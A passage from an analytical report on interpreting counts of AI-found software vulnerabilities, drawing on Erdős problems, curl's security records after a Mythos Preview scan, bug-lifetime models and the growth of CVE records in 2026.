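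Lbath and colleagues also drew a scenario in which the surge peaks and then declines. They started from the records that credit an AI system, which grew by a factor of 8.8 a year between July 2025 and September 2026 (95% interval 5.3 to 14.8). They then slowed this growth so that the peak falls in the period when three practitioners, including Adkins, expect the surge to end. The date of the peak is therefore an assumption based on the practitioners' forecast, and can't be used as evidence for it.

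In the scenario, the number halves every 10 to 24 months after the peak, based on what happened after fuzzing and code audits were introduced. Two years after the peak, it would be down to about a fifth of its peak with the faster decline and half with the slower one. A steady half-life assumes that the remaining bugs don't get harder to find. In a program with a mix of easy and hard bugs, like the invented one, the count drops quickly while the easy bugs last and then hardly drops at all. Language models are also improving faster than fuzzers did, so a new model could start another surge before the first one had faded.

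### The Erdős problems

Unlike the bugs in a large program, many open problems in mathematics are on a public list, so people can track how many remain unsolved. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions before he died in 1996. In 2023, Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website that records which are open and which are solved. The catalogue has kept growing as he adds more of Erdős's questions, but the full set has been fixed since Erdős died.

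Bloom expected and hoped from the start that modern methods would clear away the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems", according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems moved from open to solved, though some of these changes only recorded a proof that already existed. By August 2026, the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

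AI's part in this is easiest to measure in three trials that disclosed how many problems the systems attempted.

| Trial | Problems attempted | Solved by AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, January 2026 | 700 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Google DeepMind's agent, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra on a hard selection, after August 2026 | 68 | 2 | 3% |

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the January trial. Besides the five solutions that seemed new, Gemini found that eight "open" problems already had solutions in the literature. (Quanta Magazine counts four new solutions and nine existing ones.) *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports the May result, which covers only problems already translated into formal logic so that a computer could check the proofs. The agent cost a few hundred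 dollars per problem. A much simpler agent solved the same nine problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

Many other solutions came from outside these trials. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price announced that AI had solved problem 333, but learned a few hours later that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. By January 4, they had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof. On May 20, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, one of his best-known problems. On August 1, it announced solutions to three more Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements a numerator without a denominator. For most of these results, nobody knows how many other problems people tried without success.

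Mathematicians' accounts of which problems AI solved first fit the idea of depletion fairly well. Some of the earliest "solutions" needed only a search of old papers. The new proofs that followed were mostly for minor problems. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Nature that the solution of problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which none divides another, was "reasonably interesting", unlike the earlier AI solutions. The unit distance result came later, and Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that he would have recommended it to a leading journal without hesitation.

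But models were also getting better during these months, so the order can't come from depletion alone. OpenAI worked on the unit distance problem with a model that the hobbyists didn't have. Difficulty for people is also an imperfect guide to difficulty for AI. Terence Tao told Scientific American, in *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, that everyone who had worked on problem 1196 began with the same standard moves. The model instead used a formula well known in related areas. Bloom said in Physics World that AI does much better at some kinds of mathematics than at others. Most Erdős problems belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done comparatively well.

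Solving one problem can also make others easier. After the unit distance result, four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, about sums and products. The formula doesn't allow for this because it assumes constant detection rates. GPT-6 Sol's late run of discoveries in Windows didn't fit the formula for the same reason.

The last two rows of the table show how depletion can hide progress. The success rate was 2.5% in May and only 3% some months later, at a similar cost per problem, but Bloom chose the 68 problems in the later trial for their interest and difficulty from those still open in August. The four other AI systems that Adamczewski and Bloom tested on these problems, with the same budget of $300 per problem, solved none.

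## What does a low count in a heavily searched program mean?

In April 2026, Mozilla shipped fixes for the 271 Firefox bugs it had found with Claude Mythos Preview. In May, a scan with the same model found one vulnerability in curl, a data-transfer tool with about 176,000 lines of C code. Its developers estimate that curl has thirty billion installations, and people have searched it for bugs for decades.

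Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, publishes unusually full records, including the first and last release that contained each known vulnerability. Readers can therefore count the vulnerabilities that people have since found in the code that Mythos Preview scanned.

### The searches before May 2026

curl's developers compile the code with the strictest warnings, run several traditional analyzers on it and have fuzzed it since the mid-2010s. Two security firms have also audited it. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl mountain movie*, notes that the first release after Cure53's 2016 audit had eleven fewer vulnerabilities than the one before. López, Michaels and Płatek's *cURL Security Assessment* (2022) reports on the second audit, by Trail of Bits. Neither audit came close to emptying the program. According to the table that curl keeps of all its releases, the one after Cure53's audit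 still contained at least 88 vulnerabilities, and the one that came out in the week of the Trail of Bits report contained at least 67.

Stenberg's *A new breed of analyzers* dates the first accurate report that seemed to rely on AI to August 11, 2025, when Google's Big Sleep team reported a real vulnerability. In September, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project more than 200 suspected problems, most of which he had apparently found with ZeroPath, an AI code analyzer. The developers merged about 50 fixes as a result. The rest were false alarms, minor issues or points on which they disagreed. Rogers then sent two more lists, of 47 and 158 suspected problems, and Stanislav Fort of Aisle, which has its own AI analyzer, sent about 20.

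Most of these problems were small, such as mixed-up variables or memory leaks in unusual situations. One of Rogers's reports accurately described a security flaw in curl's Kerberos support for FTP. But another bug in that code made the flaw unreachable, so it never got a CVE record. The developers removed the feature.

Stenberg thinks the new tools found so much largely because they could read all of the source code. A traditional analyzer needs a working build, and curl has too many combinations of operating systems and libraries for anyone to build them all. In the formula for the expected count, this means that earlier search effort was almost zero for some of the code, so even its easy bugs were still there.

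By May 2026, AI analyzers had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, and probably to a dozen or more CVE records.

### One vulnerability, two readings

Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg accepted, but his access was delayed, and eventually someone who already had the model scanned curl for him. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the report he received on May 6, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated its severity low. Three were false positives about behavior that curl's documentation already describes, and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that weren't vulnerabilities, with barely any false positives.

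Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos Preview was "primarily marketing", since he saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools. In the same post, he wrote that the earlier AI tools had led to more fixes because they "had many more and easier bugs to find". The low count could therefore mean either that Mythos Preview was little better than those tools or that they had left little for it to find. If they had left little, the low count is not evidence that Mythos Preview was little better.

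A count of one could come from a weak scan of a program with many vulnerabilities or a strong scan of a program with few. If curl had 100 vulnerabilities left, a scan with a 1% chance of finding each would find one on average. A scan with a 50% chance of finding each would also average one if only two were left, even though it is fifty times as likely to find any particular bug. Stenberg's post doesn't give the amount of computing used, so it's also possible that a strong model didn't search for long.

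To choose between these cases, we need to know how many vulnerabilities curl contained in early May. Nobody knew then, but later searches have provided a minimum.

### What others found in the same code

Around the end of May, curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release. By June 12 it had eighteen, according to Stenberg's mailing-list letter *Daniel's week* (June 12, 2026). Release 8.21.0 fixed all eighteen later that month, four of them rated medium and fourteen low. One had been in the code since March 2001, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026).

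Release 8.22.0 followed in September with nine security fixes. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, then announced 22 more for release 8.23.0 on October 14. One was rated high, the first since October 2023. By mid-November, curl's table had 24 new entries, two more than announced, which brings the total for the three releases to 51.

Of those 51, 46 were already in release 8.20.0, which came out a week before Stenberg received the Mythos report. The scan therefore found about 2% of the vulnerabilities we now know were there. The figure is rough because the scan covered a development version rather than the release itself, and other people may already have reported a few of the 46. But more than a few vulnerabilities clearly remained after earlier tools had been used.

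They may have left little that was serious. Only one of the 51 has a high rating, and Stenberg's team rated the others medium or low. The exception is a use-after-free in HTTP/2 uploads, which entered the code in release 8.12.0 in February 2025, according to curl's list of high-severity vulnerabilities. The Mythos report listed HTTP/2 among the code it covered and reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities.

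So the scan had a low chance of finding any particular vulnerability, as in the first of the two invented cases. Other searches also found only a few, so this doesn't mean Mythos Preview is worse than its rivals. In early June, an engineer from Trail of Bits finished a week of searching curl in cooperation with OpenAI, presumably using OpenAI's models. The engineer found 22 issues, but only one was a confirmed vulnerability. The others were ordinary bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives.

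SecurityWeek credits the company Aisle with six of curl's CVE records for 2026. Aisle advertises this as a score of six to zero against OpenAI and Anthropic, although Stenberg confirmed one vulnerability from the Mythos scan. Aisle had been searching curl since September 2025, so its higher total may reflect much more effort than a single scan.

### A month without reports

Stenberg publishes the number of security fixes in each release and the length of its cycle, as in his *Release presentation* for 8.18.0 and the one for 8.19.0. The last column of the table scales the number of fixes to a common period. The figure for 8.23.0 is based on the 22 fixes he announced.

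| Release | Date in 2026 | Days in cycle | Security fixes | Fixes per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.18.0 | January 7 | 63 | 6 | 2.9 |
| 8.19.0 | March 11 | 63 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 8.20.0 | April 29 | 49 | 8 | 4.9 |
| 8.21.0 | June 24 | 56 | 18 | 9.6 |
| 8.22.0 | September 2 | 70 | 9 | 3.9 |
| 8.23.0 | October 14 | 42 | 22 | 15.7 |

Curl's maintainers were exhausted and took no vulnerability reports in July, a break they called their "summer of bliss". Stenberg expected researchers to hold their reports until the project reopened in August, with more duplicates than usual among them. The last three rows alone are therefore not good evidence that curl was running out of vulnerabilities in the summer, or that a much better model arrived in September.

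The July pause affects both releases. The 8.22.0 cycle was long, but it included a month with no new reports, and the team had little time to deal with August's reports before the release. Some of those probably went into 8.23.0. The 8.23.0 cycle was also unusually short because the team brought the release forward by a few weeks in response to the high-severity flaw.

Together, the two releases fixed 31 vulnerabilities in 112 days, or 8.3 per 30 days, a little below the 9.6 for 8.21.0. Excluding the 31 days of July raises the rate to 11.5, a little above 8.21.0's. The 11.5 is too high if researchers held their July findings and sent them later, and the 8.3 is too low if they stopped searching that month. With either rate, the apparent collapse and fourfold rebound mostly disappear.

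A monthly count of reports would be even more misleading, with a zero in July and probably a spike in August. Changes to curl's reporting program would also make months harder to compare. The project stopped paying rewards for bug reports on February 1, after a flood of worthless AI-written ones. It also moved its reporting from the HackerOne platform to GitHub and then back in March.

### New code, more searchers or newer models?

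The table shows that at most five of the 51 vulnerabilities can have entered the code after release 8.20.0, so vulnerabilities introduced after the Mythos scan cannot be the main cause.

The same holds over a longer period. In September 2025, when AI analyzers were just starting on curl, curl's table listed no known vulnerabilities in the new release, 8.16.0. It now lists 60. The project has published 70 vulnerabilities since then, so at most ten of them can come from code added after that release. A zero in the table means that nobody has yet reported a vulnerability in that release. The newest release, 8.23.0, also had a zero in mid-November.

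Either more people were searching, or the same people were searching more. *Daniel's week* of April 18, 2026 put the average at one security report every 20 hours. By late May, reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. AISLE (2026) says that Stenberg's post about the Mythos scan "unleashed a wave of research", though the increase had begun before he wrote it. According to Stenberg's *Release presentation* for 8.21.0, the project thanked a record 102 contributors in the June release, though that number includes people who contributed in ways other than searching for bugs.

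The reports were also better. In April, Stenberg put the confirmed share at 15% to 16%, about three times the 5% that Lbath and colleagues cite for 2025. Curl should therefore have about six times as many confirmed reports, since it received twice as many reports and confirmed three times the share. The project published nine vulnerabilities in 2025 and 69 in 2026 by mid-November, nearly eight times as many.

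Better models may have produced the better reports, but a model newer than Mythos Preview probably doesn't explain the June release. Twelve of the eighteen vulnerabilities in that release were confirmed within about three weeks of the Mythos report, which left little time for new models to come out. Mythos Preview was open only to selected organizations, so most of the people who reported these bugs probably used other models. By October, newer models had had more time to contribute.

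The data on affected versions can't separate the effect of more searchers from the effect of newer models, because both find bugs that were already in the code. To separate them, the project would have to record which model found each bug and how much searching it took. Stenberg says that reporters rarely mention which AI tool they used, and that the project doesn't really care.

### Does the age of new findings fall?

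Stenberg's *Approaching zero bugs?* proposes a test based on the age of bugs rather than their number. If tools can find nearly everything, they should soon clear out the old bugs, leaving only those that developers have just added. The age of newly found vulnerabilities, measured as the time between the release that introduced each one and its report, should then fall towards zero.

Long before language models, Stenberg (2017) wrote in *keep finding old security problems* that the age of curl's vulnerabilities "should logically decrease over time", but only 20 of the 64 he examined had been in public code for less than 1,000 days. Stenberg (2021), in *fixed vulnerabilities were once created*, put the average age at over seven years. In March 2026, when a flaw set a new record of 24.97 years, Stenberg posted as bagder that the average had reached eight years. The median once fell from about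 seven years to about six, but Stenberg, in *more views on curl vulnerabilities*, thought it was too early to call this a trend.

His April 2026 graphs showed that neither the average nor the median age of all vulnerabilities found so far had begun to fall. A drop in ordinary bug fixes, his second sign that a project is running out of bugs, hadn't begun either. He concluded that curl wasn't close to zero bugs, but warned that a single project is a very weak basis for statistics.

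The records since April support the same conclusion. An older list from curl shows that five of the eleven vulnerabilities the project published in 2024 (45%) were in code first released in December 2023 or later. Of the 70 published in the thirteen months or so after release 8.16.0, at most ten (14%) were in newer code. Eleven is a small number to compare with, but the vulnerabilities being found are clearly not shifting toward newer code.

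About a third of the 75 vulnerabilities that the curl project has published since early February 2025 had been in the code for more than eight years. The release that followed Cure53's audit in November 2016 has 88 known vulnerabilities. The project had published 62 of these by early February 2025, and the other 26 are among the 75 published since.

The rate of bug fixes in curl fell from 5.8 a day in the cycle for 8.20.0 to 4.9 and then 4.3 in the next two. But it was 4.2 in the cycle before 8.20.0, when nobody thought curl was running out of bugs. The developers were also spending much of their time on security reports.

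The age test can mislead in several ways. One is that Stenberg averages the ages of all vulnerabilities ever found, and that average changes slowly. When curl had 188 vulnerabilities with an average age of eight years, another 20 with an age of zero would have lowered the average only to 7.2 years. A graph that showed each year's findings separately would reveal the change much sooner.

The age of newly found bugs can also fall while many bugs remain. Suppose developers add ten easy bugs and ten hard ones to a program each year. Tools find each easy bug within a month, but have a 1% chance per year of finding each hard one. After ten years, the program holds about 95 hard bugs, and the tools find about one of them a year. Ten of every eleven bugs they find are less than a month old, so the program looks nearly clean by this test.

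The opposite error is also possible. If developers stop changing a program, every bug in it gets older, and the last one anyone finds will be among the oldest.

In curl, better tools may be raising the age of the findings. By May 2026, the developers were using AI to review proposed changes before merging them. A bug they catch at that stage never reaches a release, so it never becomes a published vulnerability. This keeps some of the youngest bugs out of the records, which could partly explain why the share from new code fell from 45% to 14% or less.

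## How does changing code affect the count?

Few of the vulnerabilities found in curl in 2026 were in new code. But the developers of an active program keep adding bugs, so over several years the number found each month depends on how fast they add them.

### Bugs arrive and leave

The simplest model of a changing program needs only two numbers. Developers add b new bugs a month, and searchers find, and maintainers fix, a share r of the existing bugs each month. The rate r combines the detection rate and the effort from the formula for the expected count. If N is the number of bugs in the program, then:

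dN/dt = b − rN

The left side is the change in N per month. While developers add more bugs than maintainers fix, N grows, and the number of fixes, rN, grows with it. Additions and fixes balance when rN = b, so N settles at b/r.

Searchers find rN bugs a month. Once the number of bugs in the program levels off, this equals b, the number developers add each month. Better searchers leave fewer bugs in the program, but in the long run they don't find more per month.

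They do cause a temporary surge. Suppose developers add 10 bugs a month and r is 0.02. The program settles at 500 bugs, and searchers find 10 a month. Then a new system raises r to 0.1. Findings jump to 50 a month, because the 500 bugs are still there, and then fall back towards 10 as the stock shrinks to 100. After t months, searchers find this many per month:

10 + 40e^(−0.1t)

The surge yields 400 extra findings in all, which is the difference between the old stock and the new one.

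If the new system arrives on January 1, the annual totals are 120 in the year before, then about 400, 204 and 145. Throughout the last three years, r is five times its old value. But the rise from 120 to 400 looks like a 3.3-fold improvement in searching, and the fall from 400 to 204 looks like a loss of half its power. Only the jump at the start, from 10 to 50, gives the right ratio, and a better model, a better harness or more effort could have caused it.

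The count can even stay flat during rapid progress. If searchers kept finding 50 bugs a month, the stock would shrink by 40 a month. After ten months only 100 bugs would remain, so r would have to be 0.5, five times its value at the start of the surge.

An increase in b affects monthly findings much more slowly. If developers begin adding 20 bugs a month while r stays at 0.02, monthly findings take almost three years to rise from 10 to 15. So a sudden jump in findings is more likely to come from a change in searching than from worse code.

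The model leaves out bugs that developers remove by accident when they delete or rewrite code. If 2% of the bugs disappear this way each month, searchers with an r of 0.02 find only half the bugs that arrive, or 5 a month. Searchers with an r of 0.1 find about 8. Ability then does affect the long-run count, but a fivefold increase in r raises the count by much less than fivefold.

### How long vulnerabilities live

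The starting value of 0.02 is realistic for open-source software before language models. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) collected 5,914 CVE records from 11 projects and estimated how long each flaw was in the code before it was fixed. The average was 1,501 days, or about 49 months. If maintainers remove a constant share r of the bugs each month, lifetimes should follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/r, so an average of 49 months gives an r of about 0.02. The exponential distribution fitted 98% of the data well.

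The average lifetime of a bug ranged from 758 days in Chromium, the code base behind the Chrome browser, to 3,169 days in tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. If developers added bugs to both at the same rate, the number reported per month would eventually be the same for both, but tcpdump would contain about four times as many bugs.

The average lifetime also rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought this was probably because the code base was aging while developers kept adding bugs at least as fast as before. They rejected the explanation that maintainers were catching up and leaving fewer young bugs to find, because that would have changed the shape of the distribution, which stayed exponential.

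A model with a single rate does not fit Firefox. Firefox vulnerabilities had an average lifetime of 1,339 days, or 44 months, and Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. If the number of bugs had been steady, Firefox should have contained roughly 900 to 1,300 of them. At its April 2026 pace, Mozilla would have fixed them all in about three months, but it was still fixing about 12 bugs a day in late October.

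Better models may have kept the pace up, but Firefox probably also had far more bugs than we would estimate from the bugs' lifetimes. Researchers can measure a bug's lifetime only once someone has found it. Bugs that the older methods almost never found had an r close to zero, so they could pile up for decades without appearing in the lifetimes or the monthly counts. The count before a surge therefore gives b only for the kinds of bugs that people could find at the time.

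### Safer languages in Android

Android, Google's phone operating system, shows what happens when b falls. Around 2019, its developers began writing more of their new code in languages such as Rust, which prevent most memory-safety bugs, and left most of the old code in place. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019. Google (2024) projected 36 for 2024, based on 27 by September. Memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% of all Android vulnerabilities over the same period, and to below 20% in 2025.

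Google explains the fall with the same exponential decay. If the average vulnerability lasts 2.5 years, as in Android and Chromium, a fraction e^(−5/2.5) of the original vulnerabilities remains after five years. Five-year-old code should therefore have about 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. With the longer lifetimes from the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, the factor is 3.4.

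If developers had stopped adding memory-safety bugs in 2019, and bugs had a lifetime of 2.5 years, there would have been about 30 findings in 2024. The actual number was almost that low even though developers were still writing new C++. Google suggests that its parallel work to make the old code safer may have helped. Findings fell by 84% while Google kept looking for these bugs, so the fall isn't a sign that its searchers got worse.

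Google also says that the vast majority of vulnerabilities are in new or recently modified code. That claim is too strong for the open-source projects, where half of the vulnerabilities had been in the code for about three years or more.

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) estimates 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust, compared with about 1,000 for C and C++. The Rust figure comes from a single bug in about five million lines, and people have had less time to search that code. Neither the low bug count nor the shorter search time is likely to explain much of such a large gap.

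### Fixes that fail

Some fixes leave the bug in place or add a new one. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, Li and Paxson (2017) studied 4,080 fixes in 682 open-source projects. They looked for vulnerabilities that had needed several changes over more than a day, and checked 50 of these by hand. From this sample, they estimated that about 7% of all security fixes were incomplete and about 5% introduced new errors, though not necessarily security flaws. Both figures are probably too low, because the method misses follow-up fixes that don't mention the original one.

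At these rates, failed fixes hardly change the count. If 7% of fixes leave the bug in place and someone has to find it again, monthly findings in the example settle at 10.8 instead of 10. If 30% of fixes failed, monthly findings would settle at about 14.

AI systems now write many fixes. Lbath and colleagues report that developers rolled back 0.53% of the fixes from OpenAI's Defense Factory, a service for selected partners. That rate is much lower than the 7% and 5% for earlier fixes, but developers roll back a fix only after they notice a problem. In Li and Paxson's sample, a typical incomplete fix took half a year to complete. The Defense Factory result dates from around September 2026, so developers may not have noticed many of the failures yet.

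Less selective evidence is less favorable to AI-written changes. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 675 code changes that AI systems had proposed for security purposes. Semgrep, a tool that scans code for suspicious patterns, raised 853 alerts about newly introduced problems. Reviewers rejected the proposal with the most alerts, so the total overstates how many flagged problems reached the programs.

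### Does AI-written code add more bugs?

The most direct comparison comes from *SWE-chat* (2026), which collected recorded sessions of programmers working with AI coding agents and ran Semgrep on the code before and after each change. Changes introduced 0.47 alerts per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote at least 99% of the code, 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing, and 0.12 when people wrote everything. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly everything rose from under 20% to over 50% in eight months.

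If the alerts track real vulnerabilities, agents raise b nearly fourfold per line, and by more if they also lead people to write more software. But many alerts are harmless, and people may give agents different kinds of work from what they do themselves. The rate for all changes was 0.13, so human-only changes must have contained the great majority of the added lines. If those lines included large blocks of copied or generated code, the human rate would look too low.

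Other studies are less informative. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security checks and newer models did no better, but without a comparable failure rate for human-written code, we can't tell whether b rises. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that changes involving AI needed more follow-up work, but some of that work may be ordinary improvements. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that AI-introduced defects remain in the code longer where human review is shallow, so AI-written code may lower r in some projects as well as raise b.

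Together these studies suggest that AI-written code has raised b, but they don't show by how much, and the public records can't settle that yet. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* listed 78 vulnerabilities in AI-written code between May 2025 and March 24, 2026, after scanning 46,831 security advisories. InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the same lab counted 6 in January, 15 in February and at least 35 in March.

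The low total is weak evidence that AI-written code is safe. If r is 0.02, searchers find only 21% of new bugs within a year, so most bugs added since 2025 would still be hidden. The steep rise is also weak evidence that the code is getting worse, because the amounts of AI-written code and searching were both growing.

### Bugs that never reach a release

Developers can also use AI to review changes before merging them, as curl's developers do. If the review catches a share c of new bugs, only (1 − c)b enter the program each month. In the example, a review that catches half of the new bugs would eventually cut monthly findings from 10 to 5. Using a model to check new code could therefore lower the count permanently, even if using the same model to search old code raises it for a while.

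By 2022, Linux developers had fixed more than 3,000 bugs found by the fuzzer syzkaller, but most never got a CVE record, in some cases because developers fixed them before the next release. Alexopoulos and colleagues had expected the average age of memory bugs to rise briefly after modern fuzzers arrived and then fall considerably. They saw neither change in Linux, and the missing CVE records may be one reason. Another is that fuzzers kept improving, so new techniques still found very old bugs years later.

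Projects also differ in how they record bugs caught before release. Google found the one Rust bug in Android before any public release, but gave it a CVE record anyway so that the fix would get priority. A count of CVE records therefore includes this bug but leaves out most of the ones syzkaller found.

### Sorting bugs by when they entered the code

If people know when each bug entered the code, they can separate "old" bugs, which were there before the new system arrived, from newer ones. The table does this for the program in which r rises from 0.02 to 0.1.

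| Months after arrival | Bugs in the program | Found per month | Old bugs found | New bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 6 | 320 | 32 | 27 | 5 |
| 12 | 220 | 22 | 15 | 7 |
| 24 | 136 | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| 36 | 111 | 11 | 1 | 10 |

The number of old bugs can't grow, so if searchers suddenly find more of them, r must have risen. Worse new code therefore can't explain why reports of severe bugs at least ten years old increased so much in 2026. Ozment and Schechter separated old code from new in the same way when they studied OpenBSD. The monthly decline in findings of old bugs, about a tenth here, also gives an estimate of r.

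Counts of new bugs are harder to interpret. Developers in the example add 120 bugs a year. Searchers find about 26 of these within 12 months of their arrival if r is 0.02, and about 84 if r is 0.1. This rise in r would make new code seem about three times as buggy, even though b stayed the same.

To find when a bug was introduced, researchers usually start from its fix and use "git blame", which shows the earlier change that last touched each line. Li and Paxson took the most recent of these changes as the bug's origin, which makes bugs look too young. If someone edits a line for an unrelated reason, a ten-year-old bug on that line can appear to be a week old. The method also fails when a fix only adds lines, such as a missing check, because those lines have no history. In their data, 22.8% of the fixes only added lines.

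Alexopoulos and colleagues tested the methods on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins people had traced by hand. Li and Paxson's method underestimated the vulnerabilities' ages by 347 days on average. The method from Alexopoulos and colleagues, a weighted average of the possible dates, overestimated them by 117 days on average. Its errors for single bugs had a standard deviation of more than 900 days, so only averages over many bugs are useful. Even an average over 100 bugs had a margin of error of about 176 days.

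Some bugs have no single date of introduction. One CVE record covers missing checks in several Linux Bluetooth drivers, a problem introduced by five changes over eight years. A routine cleanup removed another Linux flaw after about a year, but the flaw came back six months later when a developer added a feature.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) instead runs analysis tools before and after each AI-written change, then follows every new problem forward to the latest version of the program. This gives a firm starting date, but only for problems that the tools can recognize immediately.

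Records of AI-written bugs also depend on identifying which code an AI wrote, which is uncertain. Vibe Security Radar uses git blame to find the change that introduced a vulnerability, then looks for traces of an AI tool, such as a co-author line. It misses AI-written code that has no such trace, and it can analyze only vulnerabilities with a public fix, which were 24% of the advisories it scanned. If more AI tools start adding these traces, the number of known AI-written bugs will rise even if b stays the same.

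## How much of the rise comes from more searching?

When people suddenly find more old bugs, their searching must have changed. They may have better tools, or they may be searching more. The public records of 2026 suggest both. The number of CVE records for January to October was 2.3 times as high as in 2025. Lbath and colleagues counted 4,302 new records in January 2026 and 16,949 in October.

### Who published the new records?

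Six issuers supplied two thirds of the increase: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft. But about two thirds of the largest issuers published more than the year before, and the number of records rose for every class of vulnerability. The share rated high or critical also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026, so trivial bugs don't explain the increase.

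Vendors and projects that issue records for their own software published 2.8 times as many records as in 2025. Between 2019 and 2025, their output had never grown more than 1.3-fold in a year. Third-party issuers, such as researchers and bug bounty programs, published only 1.6 times as many, although their output had been growing faster than that of vendors since 2022. Lbath and colleagues conclude that the owners of code have probably gained the most from AI so far.

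This pattern fits an increase in effort at least as well as an increase in ability. Owners have the money and the motive to search their whole code base, and some of them got early access to restricted models. If the only cause were better models that anyone can rent, outside researchers should have kept up more closely, at least in open-source software. Changes in how bugs are recorded may also have contributed. Mozilla began to publish a separate entry for each memory safety bug, which raised the number of entries even for bugs it would have found anyway.

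The records that name a finder also give a rough count of the searchers. From January to October 2026, they named 10,326 distinct finders, up from 3,987 in the same months of 2025. The number of finders grew 2.6-fold while the number of records grew 2.1-fold, so records per finder fell by about a fifth. First-time finders received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025. Their share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025.

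The growth in credited records therefore came from more finders, not more records per finder. Better models may still have been important. Experienced researchers may have become more productive while thousands of newcomers with one bug each pulled the average down. Many of the newcomers probably couldn't have found a vulnerability without a model. If so, better models caused some of the extra searching, and we can't fully separate the effects of the two.

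### Why so few records name an AI system

The 2,290 records from 2026 that credit an AI system are more than eight times the 268 from 2025, but they made up only 2.4% to 2.8% of the total in each quarter. The true share of AI-assisted discoveries must be higher, partly because more than half of the records name no finder. Lbath and colleagues also count a record only if its credits, or a list from a lab or vendor, name an AI system or its operator, so they miss discoveries by researchers who use a model but credit only themselves.

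Even among the records that name a finder, the 2,290 make up about 6%. AI may also have helped find some of the other 94%.

The share of records that name an AI system hardly changed during 2026, which is also odd. If AI caused most of the growth between January and October, and people kept crediting it equally often, that share should have climbed steeply. Either AI-assisted discoveries grew no faster than the rest, or a shrinking fraction of the people who used AI said so. The second explanation is plausible, because the records that name an AI system come from only a few dozen organizations each quarter, while most of the new finders had no earlier record.

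### A new model and $100 million

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a program for securing important software that included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. In its June review, Epoch AI found that the number of high and critical vulnerabilities from 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

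The jump coincided with both the model's release and an increase in spending on searches. If the number of bugs found is proportional to the amount of searching, the organizations would have found 3.6 times as many bugs in May by searching 3.6 times as much, even without a better model. Daybreak, an OpenAI program, added to the spending. Epoch AI therefore thought it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget.

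Epoch AI also cited two signs that earlier models were already good at finding bugs, but both are weak evidence. The security company AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognize several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased, but recognizing a flaw in a chosen piece of code is much easier than finding it in a large program. Pesoli and colleagues likewise argue that when a model repeats a known discovery, most of the search is over once someone has identified the right component.

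The other sign was the scan of curl that found only one vulnerability. Epoch AI inferred that earlier tools seemed to have found everything Mythos Preview could have found, but people later found dozens of vulnerabilities in nearly the same code, which weakens that inference.

The strongest reply to the budget argument comes from Epoch AI's own review, which found that Mythos Preview reported fewer false positives than earlier models and judged severity better. The model is good at building exploits, and a working exploit proves that a bug is real. People then spend less time on each genuine bug, so a fixed budget that includes their time covers more of them. According to Lbath and colleagues, independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 Mythos Preview reports they assessed.

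That is far above the 20% for Opus 4.6 in Firefox, but Mozilla had asked for unchecked crashes in that search. Some earlier systems also had high rates. In May 2025, maintainers confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs reported by RepoAudit, an AI code auditor, and in August 2025 an agent for Android apps reached 97%. These systems searched different software, and some of the code that Mythos Preview searched had been through years of expert review and fuzzing. These rates alone therefore don't show how much the new model improved.

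Organizations spent money on searching partly because the models had become worth running. Spending $100 million in credits on the older models that Mozilla had tried as code reviewers would mostly have produced more false alarms.

### The cost of an accepted finding

Pesoli and colleagues provide a way to put numbers on the value of fewer false positives. They divide the cost of a search into four parts when the goal is an accepted report with a fix:

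- G, the cost of running the model and its tools to generate candidate reports
- V, the cost of reproducing the reports, checking them and merging duplicates
- R, the cost of preparing tests and patches
- T, the cost of the maintainers' work to prioritize, review and release the fixes

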